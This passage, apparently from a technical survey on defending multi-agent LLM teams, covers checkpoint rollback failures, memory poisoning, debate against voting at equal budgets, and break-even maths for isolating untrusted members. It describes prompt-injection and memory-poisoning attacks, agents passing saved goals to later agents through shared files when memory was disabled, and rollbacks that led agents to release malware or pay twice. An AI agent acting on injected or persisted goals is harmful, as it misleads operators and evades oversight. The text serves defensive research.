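| The restored parts come from different moments | The old code returns, but the record "all tests passed" describes the new code | 28.2% |
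| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The restored plan relies on a supplier address that no longer works | 11.4% |
| The rerun takes a different course | The programmer writes another change, and an approval of the first one still counts | 67.7% |
| The rollback erases the record of an outside action | A refund has already gone out, and the team sends it again | 2.3% |

The high rates measure potential harm. Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if it involved something that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did. When they picked 30 of these cases and built an attack on each, all 30 attacks worked. In separate demonstrations on three of the five systems, rollbacks led agents to release malware as verified, forward real email when they had permission to forward only from a test account, and make two payments on one approval. None of these attacks involved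 tampering with a checkpoint.

Saving more of the system helps with some of the failures. The first two never occurred in E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine, including its files and running programs. The other three can still occur in E2B, because no checkpoint of the shop's machines includes the supplier's system. Tying each approval to one exact version of the code would prevent the examples in the second and fourth rows.

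The last failure was rare mainly because few of the test tasks involved making a payment or sending anything. A team that repairs a payment system would face it more often. Neither recording an action before taking it nor recording it afterwards reliably prevented failure in tests by Wu and colleagues. They built 96 workflows with a payment, a message or a change to an outside resource, and interrupted each one between the action and its record. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded the action first, typically because it then skipped the action.

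The remedy has to involve the outside service. If every payment carries a fixed identifier, the payment service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. The programmer might similarly protect the shop's customers with a rule against charging the same order number twice. The software, not the agent, should create and store the identifier. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which agents wrote slightly different requests after a rollback, so the outside service treated each repeat as new.

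Some effects can't be undone. If the planted request had succeeded, restoring an old checkpoint would not have brought the credentials back. The shop would have had to cancel them, issue new ones and look for payments made in the meantime. The orchestrator therefore needs a log of outside actions that a rollback doesn't alter.

### Instructions that survive in memory

Contamination can also remain in a member's memory long after the team seems to have recovered. Techno-Science reports on an experiment in which researchers ran eight small virtual worlds, each with ten AI agents, for 16 days. The agents could use tools, write to one another and keep memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content the agents would read, spread false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks.

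Some agents recognized the dangerous content and warned their neighbours, but then kept interacting with it. Some of the instructions also ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents went back to a malicious address that they had stored about 46 hours earlier. The account gives no figure for how often such delayed effects occurred, but this single case shows that a one-hour recovery test right after an attack can miss them.

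*AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, found that poisoned memories worked against most of the models it tested. Many agents seemed to trust anything they recalled, so a harmful entry could affect a harmless request in a later session. Replacing the model may not solve this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that saved goals for a later agent to pursue, even when that agent ran a different model. When researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

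Erasing all the shop's notes would also destroy the log analyst's findings. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows malicious content from the moment an agent saves it, requires a repair to remove or correct that content while preserving the meaning of every harmless memory the agent needs.

Memory systems are poorly prepared for this because they rarely track which entries depend on which. According to Ding and colleagues, a test by Jung and colleagues found that current systems scored only 3% on updating the entries that depended on a changed one. Summaries make the problem worse, since they often drop their sources. Ding and colleagues also cite work by Kwon, in which an agent whose memory kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than one with an empty memory, because it was confident in the conclusion and could not correct it. The shop's members should therefore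 save the source with every note. A note such as "the delay is ten seconds, according to the forum page" is easy to find once the page is under suspicion, but would be hard to withdraw if the source were missing.

Another option is to check memories when an agent recalls them, as *TRACE* (2026) does. If the orchestrator marks the forum page as revoked, the check can hold back any note that cites the page, including copies that an earlier search missed. But if records of origin are incomplete, the check can also hold back useful notes. *TRACE* recommends that such systems give a reason for each rejection and let authorized users restore notes wrongly held back.

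### Letting the member return

Whether the reader may return depends on why it failed. If it was compromised, its model and standing instructions are unchanged, so a fresh copy with an empty context is as good as the original was before it opened the page. But the copy is also just as vulnerable, so the shop should change something before the reader resumes, for instance by blocking the page or by having the reader report through a form with no room for requests.

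The programmer can return sooner. It only followed what it had read, so it needs a clean context and a corrected input. Its permissions were already narrow enough for the checking program to stop the leak, so there is no reason to reduce them.

A faulty reader that misread ten seconds as a hundred needs its numbers checked more than it needs isolation. An adversarial reader should not return at all, because restarting it would not change its goal. The orchestrator often can't tell whether a reader is faulty or adversarial, in which case it makes sense to restore privileges in stages. At first, the reader could open only approved pages, and the tester would confirm every number it reports. After a run of good work, the shop could allow more pages and check only the numbers that affect payments.

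Good behaviour on probation is weak evidence because a hostile member can wait until probation ends. The later stages should therefore restore only access whose abuse the team could tolerate. The reader agent never needs the payment credentials, no matter how long it has behaved well.

### How rarely anyone measures recovery

Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information and 200 covered writing it, but only 27 offered any way to roll back. No work from before 2025 offered rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. They found no work in the collection that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

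Even the count of 27 overstates the progress, because it combines three abilities. Restoring a stored fact is the easiest. Reversing a half-finished task is harder, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment, is the rarest. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, so it may be missing some relevant work.

The newer experiments fill part of this gap. ESC-CR's results show how often recovery succeeds when a team may generate only two programs, and *PropGuard* reports running time as well as success. But ESC-CR steps in before a program leaves the system, so its main tests don't cover actions that have already taken effect. Ding and colleagues also point to two recent attempts at better measures. One tests whether an agent's memory can be recovered, separately from whether the agent completed its task, and the other measures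 how long a team takes to notice and correct drift in its reasoning.

The shop can run its own drill. The developers would put a harmless marker, such as an invented product name, on a test copy of the supplier's page and let the team work for an hour. They would then declare the page contaminated and start the recovery. They could measure the tokens and time the recovery took, check which uncontaminated notes had disappeared, and confirm that the repaired software still charges each order once. A few days later, they should search every member's memory and files for the marker again to catch what a quick check misses.

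## Comparing the policies at equal budgets

A debate makes more model calls than a set of independent drafts, so a better result may come from the extra computation rather than the discussion. Even at equal budgets, which policy does better can depend on how the budget is measured.

### What the budget counts

Suppose the shop's five agents answer a question about the double charges. The task and each answer are 500 tokens long, so five independent drafts use 5 × (500 + 500) = 5,000 tokens. In one round of debate, each agent then rereads the task, reads all five answers, and writes a new 500-token answer. The reading takes 3,000 tokens per agent, so the round adds 5 × 3,500 = 17,500 tokens. That brings the total to 22,500, enough for 22 independent drafts.

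Other budgets pay for fewer drafts.

| What the budget counts | Used by the drafts and one debate round | Independent drafts for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 5,000 | 10 |
| Model calls | 10 | 10 |
| Elapsed time, with five agents running at once | Two steps | 10 |
| Money, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | The price of reading 42,500 tokens | 14 |
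| All tokens | 22,500 | 22 |

If a vote on 12 or more drafts would beat this debate but a vote on ten would not, debate wins when the budget includes only generated tokens and loses when it includes all tokens. The elapsed-time row ignores reading, which is usually much faster than writing. An organization that can run 22 copies at once could also produce 22 drafts in a single step.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula. If *K* agents answer in *T* rounds, counting the first drafts as a round, and reread every earlier answer each time, the same number of tokens pays for

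*KT* + ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*

independent drafts, where *r* is the share of a draft's tokens that the agent writes. For the shop, that is 10 + 12.5 = 22.5. A second round of debate raises it to 52.5, because the history grows each time. Agents that read only their colleagues' latest answers, and not their own, use less, equal to 20 drafts after one round of debate and 35 after two.

Budgets don't always have to match exactly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that if a method with a smaller budget does at least as well as the communicating team, that is enough to rule out a benefit from communication at the team's budget. To show a benefit, the team has to beat an alternative that had at least as large a budget.

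Extra drafts are much less useful if the untrusted member writes its share of them. Suppose honest drafts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. With five drafts, one of them a lie, a majority vote is right 48% of the time. With 20 drafts, it is right 74% of the time if the liar still writes only one, but 43% if the liar writes four. If honest drafts are right 80% of the time, going from five drafts to 20 raises the vote's accuracy from 82% to 95%, even if the liar writes four of the 20. The turning point is an honest accuracy of 62.5%, below which lies and honest mistakes together make up more than half of the drafts on average.

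The orchestrator can prevent this by giving each member one vote, no matter how many drafts that member writes. It can also get the extra drafts from fresh copies of a model that don't open the reader's forum page.

### Debate against voting, with no attacker

The usual alternative to debate is self-consistency, which samples one model several times and takes a vote. In *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The tests used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense questions. Self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, and the difference was not significant in the rest.

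In these tests, each agent's budget was a window of tokens that covered both reading and writing. With a window of 3,000 tokens, one of the shop's agents has 2,500 left for its answer after reading the task. If it also reads four colleagues' answers, it has 500 left. Reading colleagues' answers therefore helps only if what the agent learns raises its accuracy by more than the lost writing room lowers it.

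Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the window size. With 1,200 tokens, voting led debate by 42 percentage points on average, partly because some debaters had almost no room to answer. The lead fell below one point at about 6,000 tokens. On school mathematics, one of the models showed no clear difference between voting and debate from there up to 32,000 tokens. The 93% therefore includes many settings in which debate had too little room to work, so it is weaker evidence about agents with large windows.

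Debate nearly matched voting when the budget counted only generated tokens. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) used 23 open models to compare a vote on nine independent samples with a debate among three agents over three rounds. Averaged over four sets of questions, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

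Voting was clearly ahead only on common-sense questions, by 2.3 points. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers. Ferreira and colleagues also found that some debate transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows unnoticed. This error had made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and correcting it removed the gap.

Agents can use a second attempt to correct themselves even without reading each other's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave ten copies of a small model three rounds, either to debate or to reconsider only their own answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens for equal or lower accuracy. Although the budgets were unequal, the result still counts against debate because the extra tokens didn't improve accuracy. In the worst case among the debating teams, at least one agent had the right answer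 but lost the vote on 32% of the problems.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern when re-examining nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the team was compared with several samples from that model. On average, teams scored 5.1 points below sampled alternatives and 1.2 points below alternatives with a matched resource. These averages may not be typical of the field, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

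In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated over three rounds and scored 56.7% on difficult multiple-choice questions, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.4% for five independent drafts.

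The best method also varies with the model and the task. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) let each method generate up to 960 tokens per question. MuSiQue questions require several facts to answer, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Questions | Model | One answer | Vote on three | Two-agent debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
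| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate won only in the first row, where it also used more of its allowance than voting did. On MuSiQue, a typical debate generated 422 to 518 tokens, while a typical vote generated 26 to 117. Giving both methods the same limit is therefore a weaker control than having them use the same amount. Ministral's poor voting result in the last row probably comes from a sampling setting that made its arithmetic erratic.

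### When talking is worth the tokens

Communication can add something that repeated sampling can't if members hold different information, if something outside the team can check their answers, or if their models make different mistakes.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the first case with a hidden profile, in which the facts that every agent saw pointed to the wrong option. Five debating agents found the right option in 18.2% of cases. A vote on 30 independent answers, each based on one agent's facts, used almost as many tokens and was right in 1.0%. But random guessing among the four options would have been right in 25%, and debates in which the agents read messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%. So although the debaters beat the vote, the result doesn't show that they combined their facts. All five agents mentioned everything they privately knew in only 6% of cases.

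A single agent given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used only 777 tokens. The shop may therefore do better if it collects each member's facts in a fixed format, checks them and gives them all to one agent, instead of letting the members discuss them.

Debate also scored higher than voting on questions where every agent had the same information. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote on 20 samples with a five-round debate among four agents, scored after the third round. Debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of the gap for Qwen comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, debate's lead with Qwen is 0.8 points.

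Zhao and colleagues suggest that debate helps when a minority has the right answer and the others can recognize it. To test this, they kept the candidate answers fixed and changed only the messages an agent read. Average accuracy was 32.5% with neutral messages and 65.5% with three messages supporting the right answer. When they removed the answers from other agents' explanations, correct reasoning still moved the models towards the right answer more than incorrect reasoning of the same length did. The incorrect explanations came from agents making honest mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well models resist an argument written to deceive them.

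A simple model from *PACE* shows why the same discussion can help one team and harm another. Let *p* be the members' accuracy before a round, *g* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and *l* the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. The round changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*

and therefore helps only if *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). Suppose members are right 70% of the time and *g* is 0.2. If *l* is 0.05, the threshold is 80% and the round adds 2.5 points. If a persuasive liar raises *l* to 0.2, the threshold falls to 50% and the same round takes away 8 points. A test that rejects wrong changes works in the opposite direction by lowering *l*.

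The orchestrator could also let members talk only when their drafts disagree. In Hu and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, Llama's three samples all differed from one another on 74 questions. Debate raised accuracy on those questions from 16% to 35%, correcting 16 wrong answers and making two correct answers wrong. Holding debates only in such cases beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, though both gains could be due to chance.

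This rule misses cases in which the drafts agree on a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues write that 66% of the questions debate helped with were such cases, but their counts for Llama give 36% (17 of 47) and reach 66% only if two-to-one votes are included. The rule's advantage is that an untrusted member can't start a debate alone, because the orchestrator never sees three different answers if the two honest members agree.

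### How often attacks must happen for isolation to pay

Isolation hinders honest work, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose open sharing and isolation have the same budget and the following invented success rates.

| Policy | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | 90% | 50% |
| Isolation | 84% | 78% |

If *a* is the share of runs that someone attacks, open sharing succeeds in 90 − 40*a* percent of all runs and isolation in 84 − 6*a* percent. The two are equal when 34*a* = 6, so isolation wins if attackers target more than about 18% of runs. In general,

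break-even share = loss in clean runs / (loss in clean runs + gain in attacked runs)

which here is 6/(6 + 28).

This calculation treats leaked credentials as no worse than an unfinished repair. Suppose a harmful action occurs in 30% of attacked runs under open sharing, 5% under isolation, and no clean runs under either policy. If the shop counts one harmful action as *w* failed tasks, isolation gains another 25*w* points on attacked runs, and the break-even share becomes 6/(34 + 25*w*).

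| One harmful action is as bad as | Isolation pays above |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the failed task | 17.6% of runs |
| 1 additional failed task | 10.2% |
| 2 additional failed tasks | 7.1% |
| 10 additional failed tasks | 2.1% |

For a team with access to payments, the weight given to harmful actions may therefore matter more than a few points of task success. Fides is an extreme example. Its full protection lowered task completion in both clean and attacked runs, so completion alone would not justify using it, however frequent the attacks. It is worthwhile only if preventing harmful actions matters more than the lost work.

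In other tests, isolation improved task success considerably. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports 98.9% accuracy on common sense questions without an attack and 16.1% under attack. Two defences that isolate suspicious members raised accuracy under attack to 73.5% and 78.9%. If the better one does at least as well in clean runs as in attacked ones, it loses at most 20 points in clean runs and gains 62.8 in attacked runs. The break-even share of attacked runs is then at most 24%. A defence that corrected members instead of isolating them reached 98.6% under attack. If it worked as well elsewhere, there would be little reason to isolate anyone.

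The same formula can show whether to add a member that might be untrustworthy. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran debates among three agents on hard mathematics problems. Two were always Llama 3.1 70B, and the third was another copy of Llama, an honest gpt-oss-120b or an adversarial gpt-oss-120b. After five rounds, the honest Llama agents were right 42% of the time with a third Llama, 71% with the honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% with the adversarial one. Compared with a third Llama, gpt-oss-120b therefore raises accuracy by 29 points if it is honest and lowers it by 20 if it is adversarial, so adding it raises accuracy on average unless the chance that it is adversarial exceeds 29/49, or 59%.

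Nilayam and colleagues also applied the formula to the share of changed answers that ended up wrong, which gave a break-even chance of 98%. The figure differs because 89% of changed answers in the team of three Llamas already ended up wrong, so an adversary could hardly raise that share, although it could still lower accuracy a lot. Anyone using a break-even figure should therefore check that it was calculated from the outcome they care about.

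They also tested the different model, gpt-oss-120b, in a team that already had an adversary. On problems where both honest members began with the right answer, at least one abandoned it in 31% of cases when both were Llama, and in 6% when one was gpt-oss-120b. That model may have helped partly because it is better at mathematics, as well as because it differs from Llama.

### The policies side by side

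The table collects measured results for the five policies. An arrow leads from the result without the policy to the result with it.

| Policy | Extra cost | Clean success | Attacked success | Harmful actions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted links | 28% to 35% fewer tokens | 3 to 8 points lower | 16% → 74% to 79% | | Weak, because each figure comes from a different system |
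| Enforced message limits | | 84% → 50% | 72% → 50% | 152 successful attacks → 0 | Moderate, from one system with a single agent |
| Voting on independent drafts | Nine drafts instead of one | 80% → 85% | | | Strong for clean runs, only arithmetic for attacked ones |
| Review | | 76% → 77% | 43% → 75% | | Conflicting |
| Recovery | No more programs than an ordinary retry | 73%, without a sound comparison | 1% → 83% | 1 unauthorized program in 1,992 attacked problems | Moderate for short programs, weak for actions that have already taken effect |

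The rows can't be ranked because their tasks, models and attacks differ. For instance, the 83% for recovery comes from programming problems that the agent could solve without its colleagues' messages.

The token saving in the first row is based on only ten tasks in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which cuts links that might carry poisoned memories. The loss in clean runs comes from ScaleMAS agents that could not see one another's findings, and the gain under attack comes from the isolation defences in *When Agents Go Rogue*. Other evidence suggests that fewer links can save tokens without lowering accuracy. In tests of *TodyComm* (2026) with two to four adversaries among six agents, limiting each agent to one or two links kept accuracy level or raised it. The benefit may be small when only one member is bad. *TopoDIM* (2026), which designs a communication graph for each task, lost 0.3 points on programming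 problems when one agent turned bad, compared with 1.2 points for an ordinary debate.

The second row is for Fides. The voting figures come from Ferreira and colleagues, who compare voting with a single answer. Nine drafts use less than a third of the tokens that a debate of similar accuracy uses.

The review row shows results for Challenger and Inspector used together in the programming team with one faulty coder. Results for Challenger were less encouraging when Zhou and colleagues later tested it against poisoned memory in their evaluation of INFA-GUARD. It lowered attack success after three rounds from 38.3% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini, but raised it from 44.0% to 54.3% with the much larger Qwen3-235B. An organization that changes its model should therefore test its reviewers again.

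The recovery row shows ESC-CR, which Xu and colleagues compared with an ordinary retry at the same limit of two programs. Its clean result has no sound comparison because the undefended agent completed so few tasks even without an attack. Restoring a saved state can be fast. In *ElephantAgent* (2026), all ten recoveries from an injection attack returned to a clean checkpoint, and checking and resealing the state took 40 milliseconds. That doesn't include the work the agent had to redo, which would probably take far longer.

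### An experiment that would fill the gaps

No published study seems to have tested checks, recovery and limits on sharing together, with one untrusted member and the same budget for every policy. Some studies come close. *BRA-Audit* (2026) examines where to place a limited number of checks in a team and counts total tokens. Nilayam and colleagues kept the number of agents and rounds equal and included one adversary, but varied only the team's membership.

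An experiment could use the shop's setup of five agents and an orchestrator. Link limits, checks and recovery can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Two more policies, a single agent working alone and a vote on independent drafts, would make ten. Testing every combination matters because the mechanisms may overlap. For example, a reviewer may add little if link limits already stop most bad content.

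Every policy would have the same limit on total tokens, say 60,000 per task, including those used for reviews, rejected attempts and recovery. A policy that finishes early could use the remaining tokens for more drafts or tests, so that its efficiency counts in the comparison. The researchers would also record generated tokens, calls, cost in money and elapsed time, and repeat some tasks at half and double the limit to see whether the best policy changes.

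The tasks should include questions that everyone can answer from the same material, problems in which each member holds a different fact, and work with simulated accounts where harmful actions are possible. Each task would run four times, once with no untrustworthy member and once each with a faulty, a compromised and an adversarial member. The untrusted member's position would change between tasks, and the team would not know it. The attacker should know which policy it faces and have the same resources to prepare for each one. Otherwise, an unfamiliar defence may look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it.

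*MESA* (2026) has a good way to compare clean and attacked runs. It runs a task normally, then repeats the task with plausible but wrong information on one link and lets every agent that receives this information react freely. The difference between the two runs shows what the wrong information caused. The clean runs would also give the rate of unauthorized actions without an attack.

A program would check the final state of the accounts and files. For every policy, the researchers would report resource use, unauthorized actions, and success with and without an attack. For the recovery policies, they would also search the members' memories several days later for the bad content.

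With 500 tasks per policy, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 84% success. Pairing results by task would raise that chance. If a policy produced no harmful actions in 500 attacked runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be too high for a team that handles payments. Ten policies, 500 tasks and four runs per task would require 20,000 runs and at most 1.2 billion tokens, not counting the repeats at other ceilings. The results would supply all four success rates in the break-even formula for any two policies. Each shop could then add its own estimates of how often it will be attacked and how much a harmful action would cost.
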